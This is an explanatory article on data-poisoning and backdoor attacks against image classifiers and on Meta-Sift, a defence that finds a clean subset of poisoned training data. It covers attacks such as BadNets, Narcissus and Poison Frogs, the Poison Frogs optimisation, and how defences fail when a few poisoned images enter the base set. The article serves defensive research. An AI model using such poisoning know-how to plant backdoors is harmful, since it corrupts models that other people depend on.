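# Finding clean data in a poisoned dataset by training on one part and testing on the other

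## Poisoned training data and the need for a clean subset

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes the features, labels or both of some of a machine-learning model's training examples, to harm the finished model or control what it does on chosen inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists poisoning among the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning, along with evasion (altering an input to a finished model) and attacks on privacy. Poisoning is a practical worry because so much training data comes from strangers. The image model CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts collected from the internet, and an attacker can leave altered images on a website and wait for a scraper to pick them up.

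Many defences against poisoning start from a small set of examples that the defender knows to be clean, called the base set. A defender whose whole dataset came from strangers has no such set, and may have to find one inside the poisoned data.

### Training on traffic signs

Take a dataset of photographed traffic signs. Each example is a pair: an image, whose pixels are its features, and a label such as "stop", "speed limit" or "warning". A classifier is a function with adjustable parameters θ that turns an image into a probability for each class. Its loss on an example measures how far the prediction is from the label. The usual choice for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. If the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 and the label is "stop", the loss is about 0.1. If the same picture bears the label "speed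 limit", and the model gives that class 0.05, the loss is about 3. Training looks for the parameters with the smallest total loss:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} L(\theta, z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the i-th image together with its label. In practice, a program repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and moves θ slightly in the direction that lowers their loss. The sum does not distinguish true labels from false ones, so fitting a false label lowers the total loss just as well as fitting a true one.

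Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, exploited this on a dataset of 8,612 US road images. They added a sticker the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) to pictures of stop signs and labelled the results as speed-limit signs. Models trained on the mixture classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the sticker. Average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without poison. An owner who checked only the average would find little wrong, although with the bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The team then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

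In a backdoor attack, poisoned data trains the model to give the attacker's chosen output whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger.

### What the attacker alters

*Meta-Sift* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2023, sorts poisoning attacks by whether the attacker changes only the labels, only the features, or both.

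Label flipping changes the labels of training images but not the images themselves. In the targeted form, the attacker gives images of a source class the label of a target class, for example by labelling all of one supplier's stop signs as speed limits. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, tested this in federated learning, where many participants train on their own private data and a server averages the resulting models. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, 40% of the participants relabelled their dogs as cats. The shared model then recognised no dogs, while its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. The cruder random form spreads false labels over all classes to lower overall accuracy. Label flipping requires no skill or knowledge of the model, which may be why it remains, with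 backdoors, the most discussed kind of poisoning in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning.

Attacks that alter features but leave the labels correct, called clean-label attacks, are harder to build. Putting the sticker on genuine speed-limit signs hardly works, because those pictures already contain everything a model needs to recognise a speed-limit sign, so the sticker adds nothing. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan et al., 2022), which has the same two lead authors as *Meta-Sift*, found that on CIFAR-10 the attacker would have to poison something like 70% of the target class this way. The paper's own attack replaces the arbitrary sticker with a faint pattern optimised to push an image towards the inside of the target class. Altering 0.05% of Tiny-ImageNet, a larger image collection, made a model assign 85.81% of triggered test images to the attacker's chosen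 class, compared with 1.72% for earlier clean-label attacks at the same poison ratio. The attacker needs examples from the target class and some public images of the same general sort, but nothing from the other classes.

A clean-label attack can also do without a trigger. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, aim at one particular test image *t*, say a photograph of a certain stop sign. The attacker starts from an ordinary speed-limit image *b* and computes a poison image *p*:

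$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

The function *f* gives the activations of the network's last hidden layer, which the final layer uses to pick a class. The left-hand term pulls the poison's activations towards those of *t*, and the right-hand term keeps its pixels close to *b*, so that a person still sees a speed-limit sign and labels it as one. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. A model trained on clean data would misread *p* as a stop sign. In a feature collision, as this attack is called, the model is instead trained with *p* labelled "speed limit" and must shift its boundary to fit it. Because the activations of *t* are so close to those of *p*, *t* tends to end up on the speed-limit side too.

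When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the final layer of a network that told dogs from fish, the attack succeeded with a single poison image in all 1,099 trials. This was partly because the layer had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit almost anything. When they trained every layer, on CIFAR-10, the attack needed about 50 poison images and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

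BadNets changes both features and labels, covering part of each poisoned image with a patch. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes the Blended attack, which also changes both but mixes a pattern into the image instead. Chen, Liu and colleagues achieved a success rate above 90% with about 50 poisoned faces among about 600,000 training images, even though they assumed an attacker who knew neither the model nor the rest of the data. A person inspecting the data could catch false labels, such as "speed limit" on a stop sign with a sticker, but a Narcissus image appears to be correctly labeled.

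### Why defences start from clean data

In *Meta-Sift*, Zeng and colleagues distinguish four families of defence, and each has its own use for a base set.

- Poison detection examines the training examples one by one. A detector based on the frequency content of images, for example, works from 100 clean ones.
- Detection of backdoored models begins with a finished network. A common method searches for a pattern that drives the network towards a single class when pasted onto clean images.
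- Backdoor removal pastes a reconstructed trigger onto clean images and trains the model further on them, so that it unlearns the link between sticker and speed limit.
- Robust training accepts the dirty dataset, and drops or plays down examples so that the model does best on a clean validation set.

Most of these methods need fewer than 1,000 clean examples, often less than 1% of the dataset. An owner who can photograph some signs can supply them. But an owner who scraped or bought all the data has no examples known to be clean, and a handful of poisoned images in the base set can be enough to make the defence fail.

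### The sifting problem and its measures

Sifting means selecting a clean subset from a dataset that may contain poison. It resembles outlier detection, the search for abnormal examples, and an outlier detector can serve as a sifter if one keeps the examples it scores as most normal. But success is judged differently in the two tasks.

Suppose that 1,000 images are labeled "speed limit" but 200 of them are really stickered stop signs. An outlier detector is meant to catch as many outliers as possible, so one that flags 190 of the 200 and no clean images performs very well. But the remaining 810 images include 10 poisoned ones, or 1.2%, and a base set drawn from them at random would probably contain some. A sifter can discard 700 of the clean images and still succeed, as long as the 100 it keeps are all clean. The defender also doesn't know which attack to expect, so the same procedure has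 to work against flipped labels, stickers and patterns too faint to notice.

Precision is the share of the selected examples that are clean. The corruption ratio (CR) is the remainder, the share that is poisoned. Neither allows a fair comparison between attacks, because a blind draw from a lightly poisoned dataset already looks good. *Meta-Sift* therefore divides by the corruption ratio of random selection, which gives the normalised corruption ratio:

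$$\text{NCR} = \frac{\text{CR}}{\text{CR}_{\text{rand}}} \times 100\%$$

In the speed-limit class above, random selection gives a corruption ratio of 20%. A sifter that picks 100 images, 3 of them poisoned, has a precision of 97%, a corruption ratio of 3% and an NCR of 3/20, or 15%. If only 5% of the class were poisoned, the same 3 bad images would give an NCR of 60%, much closer to the 100% expected from random selection.

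An NCR of 0% means the selection contains no poison, and 100% means it is no better than chance. The maximum score depends on how much of the class is poisoned. If a tenth is poisoned, a selection made up entirely of poison scores 1,000%. When poison is rare, a score of 0% on a single run is weak evidence that a method does better than chance. For example, if 10 of 1,000 images are poisoned, a random draw of 100 contains none of them about one time in three.

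The attack success rate (ASR) measures the trained model, whereas NCR measures the selection. ASR is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. For the stop signs in BadNets, it ranged from 90.3% to 94.2%. A defender wants it to be low after applying the defence.

### One optimisation inside another

*Meta-Sift* treats the search for clean data as a bilevel optimisation, an optimisation problem whose objective depends on the solution of another. The generic form takes two lines:

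$$\min_{x} \; F(x, y^*(x))$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad y^*(x) \in \arg\min_{y} \; f(x, y)$$

The lower line is the inner problem of finding the *y* that minimizes *f* for a given *x*. The upper line is the outer problem of choosing *x* so that *F* is best when *y* is the solution to the inner problem. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) uses the terms leader and follower. For example, a city that sets a road toll is a leader, and the drivers who then choose the routes that suit them are followers. The city has to judge the toll by the resulting traffic.

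In machine learning, the inner problem is often to train a model with parameters *y*, while *x* controls some aspect of the data. Attackers also use this form. In Sleeper Agent, a clean-label attack described in the Narcissus paper, the inner problem is to train the victim's model and the outer problem is to design the poison.

Such problems take a lot of computation because each candidate *x* requires solving the inner problem again, which here means training a network. According to *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026), they can be very hard even when all their functions are convex (bowl-shaped, with no false valleys), and a neural network's loss is not convex. The inner problem may also have many equally good solutions. Theorists can stipulate that the one most favourable to the outer objective counts, but a training run ends at whichever solution the optimiser reaches. *On Implicit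 Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) treats this ambiguity as normal for large networks. The value of a given *x* then depends partly on how the network was trained.

For sifting, *x* is a division of the data. The defender puts some of the sign images into a training split, fits a model to them, and measures its loss on the rest, the held-out split. If the training split is clean and the stickered stop signs are all in the held-out split, the model has not been trained on any sticker that means "speed limit". It classifies those images as stop signs and gives their labels a low probability, so the cross-split loss is high. If the stickered signs are spread evenly over both splits, the loss is lower, because the model has learnt the sticker and also classifies the clean held-out images well. A defender who knows nothing about the attack can therefore look for the division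 with the highest cross-split loss and hope that its training split is clean. Zeng and colleagues expect this to work against poisoning in general, because every attack alters features or labels and so moves the poisoned examples away from the clean ones. Flipped labels fit that reasoning well, and so do the images of Poison Frogs, which a clean model misclassifies. Narcissus fits it less well, because its labels are correct and its trigger points into the labelled class, so a model trained on clean signs might have a low loss on those images too.

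## How pure the clean subset must be

New defences still rely on a clean base set. *SCR* (2026), a method for detecting backdoor poisons, assumes a small set of labelled clean images, and *SAGE* (2026), which cleans a training set, starts from a few independently verified examples. A defender who must pick the base set from poisoned data will probably include some poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues measured how much damage a few such images do, and whether existing filters or human inspectors could keep them out.

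### Defences with a contaminated base set

Zeng and colleagues ran five defences with a clean base set, and again with some poisoned examples mixed into it. They tested MW-Net against randomly flipped labels and the others against BadNets. The data came from CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (39,209 German traffic signs).

| Defence | Base set | Measure | Random guess or no defence | Clean base set | Contaminated base set |
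|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 from CIFAR-10 | poisons caught (higher is better) | 50% | 99.95% | 3.11% (1 poisoned) |
| MNTD | 1,000 from MNIST | AUC (higher is better) | 50% | 99.92% | 62.78% (10 poisoned) |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 from GTSRB | ASR (lower is better) | 97.4% | 18.83% | 62.67% (30 poisoned) |
| I-BAU | 1,000 from GTSRB | ASR (lower is better) | 97.4% | 12.58% | 81.82% (8 poisoned) |
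| MW-Net | 100 from CIFAR-10 | accuracy (higher is better) | 69.99% | 91.18% | 81.84% (20 poisoned) |

The frequency detector examines how an image's brightness varies on fine and coarse scales, where triggers tend to leave traces. One poisoned image in its base set was enough to make it miss nearly all the poison, while tossing a coin for each image would have caught half. All BadNets poisons carry the same patch, so a single one marked "clean" probably leads the detector to treat the patch as normal. The exact figure is less reliable than it looks, though, because a larger number of poisoned images apparently did less harm in a later test in the same paper. The 100 base images in that test came at random from data with 5% poison, so about five of them would have been poisoned. The detector still caught 44.88% of BadNets poisons, which is useless as a defence, compared with 89.27% when the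 base set was clean.

MNTD inspects trained networks. It uses the base set to train 256 clean and 256 backdoored networks, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. The AUC is the probability that this classifier ranks a random backdoored network above a random clean one. If the base set contains poison, the supposedly clean networks may have a backdoor too, which would explain why ten poisoned digits in 1,000 removed most of MNTD's advantage over guessing.

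Neural Cleanse and I-BAU remove backdoors from a finished model. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, explains that Neural Cleanse relies on a backdoored model needing a smaller pixel change to switch an image to the attacker's class than to any other class. Neural Cleanse uses that small change as its reconstructed trigger and adds it to some of the clean images. I-BAU, from *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021), makes no assumption about the trigger's shape. In each of several rounds, I-BAU fits a perturbation to clean images and trains the model to unlearn it, according to *defense.i_bau* in the documentation of BackdoorBench, a public library of attacks and defences. I-BAU can work with only 100 clean images, but it is very sensitive to poison among them.

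Zeng and colleagues attribute I-BAU's greater fragility to its patching fewer base-set images than Neural Cleanse does. Training on patched images with their true labels weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's class, but any poisoned images in the base set strengthen it because they carry both the trigger and the attacker's label. In a hypothetical case, eight poisoned images would hardly matter against 200 patched ones, but they could cancel much of the effect of 20. The explanation is plausible, though the paper doesn't test it by varying the number of patched images. When both methods received base sets drawn at random from contaminated traffic signs, I-BAU's ASR was between 93% and 99% across five attacks, about the same as with no defence. For Neural Cleanse it was between 59% and 71%.

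MW-Net, which learns a weight for each training example, tolerated much more contamination. When a fifth of the base set had false labels, it kept a little over half of its improvement in accuracy. The training data had the same share of false labels, so a base set drawn from it at random would on average be just as clean. MW-Net may therefore be of some use against this sort of noise without any sifter.

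According to the abstract of *Meta-Sift*, the five defences deteriorate dramatically when less than 1% of the base set is poisoned. But the paper's figures show this only for I-BAU, at 0.8%. The base set was exactly 1% poisoned for the frequency detector and MNTD, 3% for Neural Cleanse and 20% for MW-Net. The comparison includes only one contaminated result for each defence, so it doesn't show the poison level at which each begins to fail.

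In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured such a decline for a newer defence, which repairs backdoored versions of CLIP. GARD distorts clean images to move the model's internal representation of them as far as possible, then trains the model to represent the distorted and original images alike. Its base set contained 20,000 images, 20 from each of 1,000 classes. With no poison, the ASR was 0.82%. One poisoned image raised it to 19.03%, two to 68.68%, and 20 to 98.80%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 60–61%.

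One poisoned image in 20,000 is only 0.005%, which makes GARD look more fragile than it is. Wang and colleagues put all the poison in the attacker's target class, where a single poisoned image joined only 20 clean ones. When they removed the target class from the clean base set, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 0.03%. The effect therefore depends on which classes contain the poison as well as how much of it there is.

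Some methods are less sensitive to impurity. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that makes small changes to a model's parameters and checks whether the loss on a new input changes together with the losses on a trusted set. Its performance declines only gradually as the share of trusted examples containing the attack's trigger rises to 5%. One version averages over the trusted examples, which may explain this, since a few bad examples change an average only slightly.

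### Existing filters as sifters

Zeng and colleagues used five outlier detectors that need no clean data as sifters, keeping the 100 images with the lowest outlier scores in each CIFAR-10 class. The attacks targeted the class "dog". For label flipping, 1,000 cat images were labeled "dog". Narcissus and Poison Frogs each altered a tenth of the dog images, and for BadNets, images with a patch made up a third of the class. The table gives the precision within the target class, not over all 1,000 selected images.

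| Filter | Flipped labels | Narcissus | Poison Frogs | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 83.3% | 90% | 90% | 66.7% |
| Distance to class mean | 92% | 90% | 90% | 63% |
| Distance to inverted class mean | 93.3% | 0.0% | 72.7% | 62.0% |
| Spectral filtering | 82.7% | 94.0% | 87.0% | 76.0% |
| Early-loss scanning | 69.0% | 82.0% | 92.4% | 67.0% |
| Self-influence | 72.0% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 70.3% |

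Half of the 20 results are below random selection. Some of the gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance. If a tenth of a class is poisoned, the precision of a random draw of 100 images has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so a precision of 88.3% is no evidence that a filter does worse than random selection. Chance doesn't explain the large gaps, but the way each filter computes its score usually suggests a reason for them.

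The simplest score is an image's distance to the class mean. The filter averages the pixels of all images in a class and keeps the images closest to that average. A small patch or a faint pattern hardly changes this distance, so it barely separates poisoned images from clean ones. The average also includes the poisoned images, which shifts it towards them.

The model-inversion variant replaces the average with a representative image of each class, reconstructed from a model trained on the whole dataset. Under Narcissus, all 100 of the "dogs" closest to the reconstruction were poisoned. Because the Narcissus pattern points into the target class, a model trained on it probably treats it as strong evidence for "dog". A dog reconstructed from that model would then contain the pattern, and the images closest to it would be the poisoned ones. On GTSRB, the filter also selected only poisoned images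 from the target class. On PubFig, a collection of faces, it did somewhat better than chance, with an NCR of 74.1%.

Spectral filtering uses the features *f* that a trained model computes for each image. It finds the direction *v* along which the features of a class vary most, the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix, and measures how far each image lies from the average $\bar f$ in that direction:

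$$s_i = \left( v^\top (f(x_i) - \bar f) \right)^2$$

This helps if the poison is separate from the clean images, as it was to some extent under BadNets. If the poison lies among them, *v* mostly captures ordinary differences between dogs, and the filter removes unusual clean images. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, warns that clean-label and feature-collision poisons defeat plain spectral filters because attackers craft them to lie on or near the legitimate data.

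Early-loss scanning relies on the fact that a model learns most triggers quickly. After five passes through the data, backdoored images tend to have a lower loss than clean ones, so the filter discards low-loss images and keeps those with the highest loss. With flipped labels this is exactly the wrong rule. A cat labelled "dog" has a high loss early in training, and the filter keeps it. When 20% of all CIFAR-10 labels were randomly wrong, the NCR was 451%, which means that about 90% of the selected images had false labels. (The paper also reports 733% for this filter under one form of the Blended attack. That can't be right, because with 20% poison even a selection made up entirely of poison scores only 500%.)

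Self-influence estimates how much a training image affects the training loss. The filter uses the negative of this estimate as its outlier score, so it keeps the images with the highest self-influence. A model has to memorise a false label to fit it, so mislabelled images may well have high self-influence. That would explain the poor 72.0% under label flipping.

These filters can do very well against a particular attack. Self-influence selected no poison under another clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, even with 40% of the target class poisoned, and spectral filtering selected none in cases of targeted label flipping on GTSRB. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which filter to use. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the best of the five filters left 24 poisoned images among the 100 dog images it selected. The other nine classes contained no poison, so the base set of 1,000 had 24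 poisoned images, three times the number that disabled I-BAU on traffic signs.

### Human inspection

Zeng and colleagues also recruited 48 professional labellers from three companies. They prepared a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for each of 16 attacks and poisoned 10% of each set. Three labellers inspected each set, and nobody inspected more than one, so experience with one attack could not help with another. A web page showed each image with its label, and the labeller had to decide whether the image was clean and matched the label.

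The labellers caught 91.67% of the images with flipped labels. Across ten attacks that changed both image and label, they missed 10.8% of the poison on average. Across five attacks that changed only the image, they missed over 86%, compared with about 90% for someone who flagged a tenth of the images at random. The labellers also rejected 9.13% of the clean images.

If false alarms were equally common under every attack, a labeller would keep about 818 of the 900 clean images. With an attack that changes both image and label, the labeller would also keep about 11 poisoned images, or 1.3% of all the images kept. A base set of 1,000 images with the same proportion would contain 13 poisoned ones, again more than I-BAU could handle. With a feature-only attack, about 9.5% of the images kept would be poisoned, barely less than before the inspection.

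Zeng and colleagues' results make it hard to believe that human inspection would prevent clean-label attacks. By their account, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* attributes vulnerability to poisoning to a lack of human supervision, which suggests that inspection would prevent such attacks.

The study is small, with one dataset and three people per attack. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and changes may be easier or harder to see in larger photographs. Three of the five feature-only attacks were versions of Narcissus, which comes from the same research group, so the 86% describes Narcissus better than clean-label attacks in general. Zeng and colleagues have published their labelling page and a Narcissus dataset so that others can repeat the test. Their instructions allow 30 minutes for 1,000 images, less than two seconds each. If the professionals worked at a similar pace, slower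 inspection might catch more.

The labellers also had to judge every image, which is harder than choosing a base set, where someone could discard anything doubtful or keep only images that several people had approved. If errors were independent, three labellers would all miss a given poison with a false label and a trigger about once in 800 cases, and a feature-only poison about 64% of the time. The real figures would be worse, because the same difficult images probably fool everyone. Careful inspection by several people might still be good enough against false labels, but it would fail against faint patterns.

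### The precision a sifter needs

Even an error rate that sounds low is too high for the more fragile defences. If each selected image is clean with probability *p*, independently of the others, a base set of *n* images is entirely clean with probability $p^n$. At 99% precision, a set of 100 images is entirely clean only 37% of the time. At 99.9% precision, the probability is 90% for a set of 100 but only 37% for a set of 1,000. MW-Net could tolerate such errors and I-BAU a few of them, but a single one may be enough to ruin the frequency detector. A sifter meant to supply any of these defences therefore has to aim for no errors.

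A sifter can reject most clean images and still fill a base set of 1,000, which is only 2% of CIFAR-10. It is difficult to find a ranking that works for every attack, because an unusually low early loss can indicate a patch, while a high one can indicate a false label. All five filters also base their standard of what is normal on the whole dataset, including the poison, which is how a reconstructed dog can end up resembling the poisoned dogs. Cross-split loss can avoid this problem because it comes from a model trained on only part of the data, but only if that part is already nearly clean.

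## Training on one part and testing on the other as an objective

A model trained only on clean data would be good for detecting poison in the rest of the dataset, but a defender who could assemble that training data would not need to sift. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat the split as the unknown. Their method, Meta-Sift, searches for the split where a model trained on one part has the highest loss on the other. This works only if a model trained on clean data has a high loss on poisoned data and no split with poison in the training part gives a higher loss.

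### Why a clean model should have a high loss on poison

Flipped labels are the easiest case. If a clean model gives an image's true class the probability *q*, the other classes share the remaining 1 − *q*, so the loss on any false label is at least −ln(1 − *q*). At *q* = 0.95 that is 3.0, compared with 0.05 for the true label. At *q* = 0.999 it is 6.9. The gap is therefore widest where the model is confident and right. It disappears if the model gives a blurred sign a probability of 0.5 for "stop" and 0.5 for "speed limit", because the loss is then 0.69 under either label.

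The same bound covers attacks that change both image and label, as long as the trigger doesn't mislead a clean model. Attackers normally use such triggers. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) includes in its definition of the threat the requirement that adding the trigger to a test image must not change the prediction of a network trained on clean data.

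In a clean-label attack the label is correct, so a high loss has to come from the changes to the image. Poison Frogs pulls an image's activations towards those of another class. The Narcissus paper, by Zeng and colleagues, describes two other earlier attacks. The hidden-trigger attack moves images of the target class towards triggered images of another class in feature space. The label-consistent attack makes an image's own class harder to recognise, either with small misleading pixel changes or by mixing in features of other classes, so that the trained model relies on the trigger instead. A clean model would probably give the correct label a low probability in all three cases.

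In an appendix to *Meta-Sift*, Zeng and colleagues report training a network on the clean portion of CIFAR-10 until its average training loss was 0.001. Its average loss on the poisoned images was 5.135, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.6% for the label in the data. The gap is very large, but the comparison exaggerates it, since clean images that the network had not trained on would have a higher loss than 0.001. The paper also gives only a single average across three attacks (targeted label flipping, BadNets and Narcissus), so a high loss on false labels could hide a low loss on Narcissus images.

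### The bilevel problem

Let *D* be the whole dataset and $D_k$ the examples labelled as class *k*, where *k* runs from 1 to *K*. The defender picks a subset $B_k$ of each class for training. Together these subsets form the training split *B*, and the examples left over, $D \setminus B$, form the held-out split. Meta-Sift's problem is then:

$$\max_{B} \; \sum_{z \in D \setminus B} L(\theta_B, z)$$

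$$\text{subject to} \quad \theta_B = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z)$$

$$|B_1| = \dots = |B_K|$$

$$|B| \geq (1-\varepsilon)|D|$$

As before, *L* is the loss, *z* is an example and θ is the model's parameters. The inner problem, on the second line, is to train a model on *B*, which gives the parameters $\theta_B$. The outer problem, on the first line, is to find the *B* with the largest sum of losses on the held-out examples. Vertical bars denote the number of examples in a set. The third line requires the same number of training examples from every class, and the fourth sets a minimum size for the training split, where ε is an upper bound on the share of poison.

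Without the last two lines, the problem would have useless solutions. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (Bao and Barzilay, 2022) uses almost the same objective to find hidden biases in ordinary datasets, and describes two ways to get a high held-out loss that reveal nothing about the data. One is to train on too few examples to learn the task, and the other is to train on one label and test on another. The method adds penalties that keep about 75% of the data in the training split and the mix of labels similar on both sides.

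Meta-Sift's two constraints together require at least (1 − ε)|*D*|/*K* examples of every class in the training split. Zeng and colleagues suggest ε = 0.5 for a defender who assumes only that clean examples outnumber poisoned ones, a standard assumption in robust statistics. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images in ten classes, this means at least 2,500 images per class in that split.

The clean majority has to exist within each class too. An attacker who poisons 60% of the dogs in CIFAR-10 alters only 6% of the dataset, but if a training split contains 2,500 of the 5,000 dogs, all of those 2,500 could be poisoned. Selecting the same number of examples from each class also causes problems when class sizes are very uneven, because the smallest class may have too few examples. The classes in GTSRB and the PubFig faces are uneven, so Zeng and colleagues select from each class in proportion to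 its size for those datasets.

Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a real dataset. CIFAR-10's training set has $2^{50000}$ subsets, and testing each one requires training a network. Bao and Barzilay also train a new model for every division they try, but they use the previous model's mistakes to choose each division and usually finish within 50 rounds. Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 instead of including or excluding it, and uses gradients to adjust the weights.

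### An example with eight points

A toy model that only counts labels is small enough to check by hand. Take eight points with the same feature value, so that the model can't tell them apart. All eight truly belong to label 0, but an attacker has flipped two of them to label 1. After training on *n* points, of which $n_y$ have label *y*, the model predicts

$$p(y) = \frac{n_y + 1}{n + 2}$$

This is a frequency with add-one smoothing, meaning the model counts one imaginary example of each label so that no probability is zero. With ε = 0.5, the training split must contain at least four of the eight points. We ignore the equal-size rule for now and assume that other points in the dataset balance the classes.

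| Training split | Probability of label 0 | Held-out split | Cross-split loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 clean | 7/8 | 2 flipped | 4.16 |
| 5 clean | 6/7 | 1 clean, 2 flipped | 4.05 |
| 4 clean | 5/6 | 2 clean, 2 flipped | 3.95 |
| 5 clean, 1 flipped | 6/8 | 1 clean, 1 flipped | 1.67 |
| 4 clean, 2 flipped | 5/8 | 2 clean | 0.94 |

In the first row, the model gives label 1 a probability of 1/8, so each flipped point has a loss of ln 8 and the total is 2 ln 8, or 4.16. No other permitted division scores as high.

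Swapping a clean training point for a held-out flipped one lowers the total to 1.67, for two reasons. One of the two large losses drops out of the sum. The training split also now contains one example of label 1, which doubles that label's probability to 2/8 and cuts the loss on the other flipped point from 2.08 to 1.39. Holding out a clean point barely changes the total. It adds a loss of 0.15 for that point, but it also makes the model slightly less confident, which lowers the loss on each flipped point from 2.08 to 1.95. The objective is therefore very sensitive to poison in the training split and hardly sensitive to a missing clean point, as a sifter requires.

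Suppose the attacker flips four of the eight points. Training on the four clean points and testing on the four flipped ones gives 4 ln 6, or 7.17, and the reverse gives the same value. Nothing in the data indicates which half is clean. If the attacker flips five, the three clean points are too few to be a permitted training split, and the best permitted split trains on the five flipped points, which gives 3 ln 7, or 5.84. Zeng and colleagues found poison in Meta-Sift's selections when half the data was poisoned.

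The size limit breaks the symmetry. Without it, the loss would favor training on the poisoned points. With two flipped labels out of eight, training on those two gives each of the six clean points a loss of ln 4. The total is 8.32, twice the score of the clean split, because so many points are held out. The limit rules out this division at ε = 0.5 but would allow it at ε = 0.75, and the defender would then end up with a base set made entirely of poison.

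### Whether a clean majority is enough

Zeng and colleagues argue that a splitting process can find clean examples as long as poisoned examples are in the minority. They do not prove that the best split is clean, and the objective as written does not guarantee it.

Four groups like the one above are enough to show this. Each group has eight points and its own feature value, so there are 32 points in total. Two groups truly belong to label 0 and two to label 1. The attacker flips two labels in each group, which poisons a quarter of the data and a quarter of each labelled class. Training on all 24 clean points gives 4 × 4.16 = 16.64, the highest score of any permitted split whose training part contains no poison.

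Another split changes one group of each kind, training only on its two flipped points and holding out its six clean ones. The other two groups stay as they were. The training split has 16 points, half the data, with eight of each label, so it satisfies every constraint at ε = 0.5. Its score is 2 × 4.16 + 2 × 8.32 = 24.95. The best training split therefore contains poison, even though clean points outnumber poisoned ones three to one in every group. The minimum size applies to the dataset as a whole, so a split can meet it by training on clean data in some groups and poison in others.

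Lowering ε to 0.25, the true share of poison, removes the problem, but a defender rarely knows that share. At this value, only eight points can be held out, and holding out the eight flipped ones gives the highest score.

It is unclear how far this carries over to real networks. The counting model learns each group separately, whereas a network trained on most stop signs will apply what it has learnt to the others, so a few false labels in one part of the data have less effect. Meta-Sift also doesn't find the exact maximum. Its search starts with every example in the training split and stops early, so it may never come close to a division like this one. In that case, part of its success comes from the search rather than the objective.

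Jin and colleagues do have a proof for a related method, which looks for data that a model can learn from a sample of itself. Take two sets *S* and *T*, draw a random fraction α of their union, train on that sample, and measure the error on *S*:

$$e(S \mid T) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[ R(\mathcal{A}(S'), S) \right]$$

Here *S′* is the random sample, $\mathcal{A}(S')$ is the model trained on it, *R* is that model's average error on *S*, and the expectation averages over samples. When *T* is empty, we write the error as *e*(*S*). The set *T* is incompatible with *S* if adding *T* doesn't lower the error, so that *e*(*S*) ≤ *e*(*S* | *T*). Jin and colleagues assume that clean and poisoned data are incompatible in both directions, and that the same is true of all their subsets. They then prove that the smallest subset with the lowest possible *e* is either all clean or all poisoned.

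This theorem doesn't show which side is clean, so the method adds a vote. It divides the data into groups and trains one model on each. Each model votes for every group on which it gets more than half the labels right, and its vote is weighted by the number of points it was trained on. The method accepts a group if its weighted votes total more than half the number of points in the dataset. In the eight-point example, the six clean points get six votes and the two flipped points get two, so only the clean group is accepted. With four points of each label, neither group gets more than four votes, so the method accepts nothing. This is better than Meta-Sift's tie, which a solver would have to break arbitrarily.

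The proof depends on the assumption of incompatibility. Jin and colleagues show that this assumption can hold for a backdoor in a linear classifier with a quarter of each class poisoned, but for neural networks they rely on experiments. Their defence brought the attack success rate below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two percentage points. One of the three attacks they tested was clean-label, so the assumption isn't limited to false labels. Meta-Sift has no guarantee of this kind, even a conditional one.

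### Honest examples that look like poison

Minority points like the two in the example can also occur without an attacker. Bao and Barzilay use the task of telling samoyeds, a white breed of dog, from polar bears. Most of the dogs stand on grass and most of the bears on snow. Suppose eight pictures show grass, six with a samoyed and two with a polar bear, and the model relies on the background. Training on the six dogs then gives a loss of 2 ln 8, or 4.16, on the two bears. This is the same loss as before, even though every label is correct.

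The same thing happened with real data in their experiments. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A language model trained on a random part of it classified 79.4% of the rest correctly, but only 27.8% when the data was split by Bao and Barzilay's method. Most pairs with words such as "not" were contradictions in the training split, while most of those in the held-out split weren't. On a set of chemical compounds, the method put 58% of those active on a certain hormone receptor into the training split. Of those that were also active in a second test, it put only 17% there, although it never received that test's results. Neither dataset had been poisoned for the experiment.

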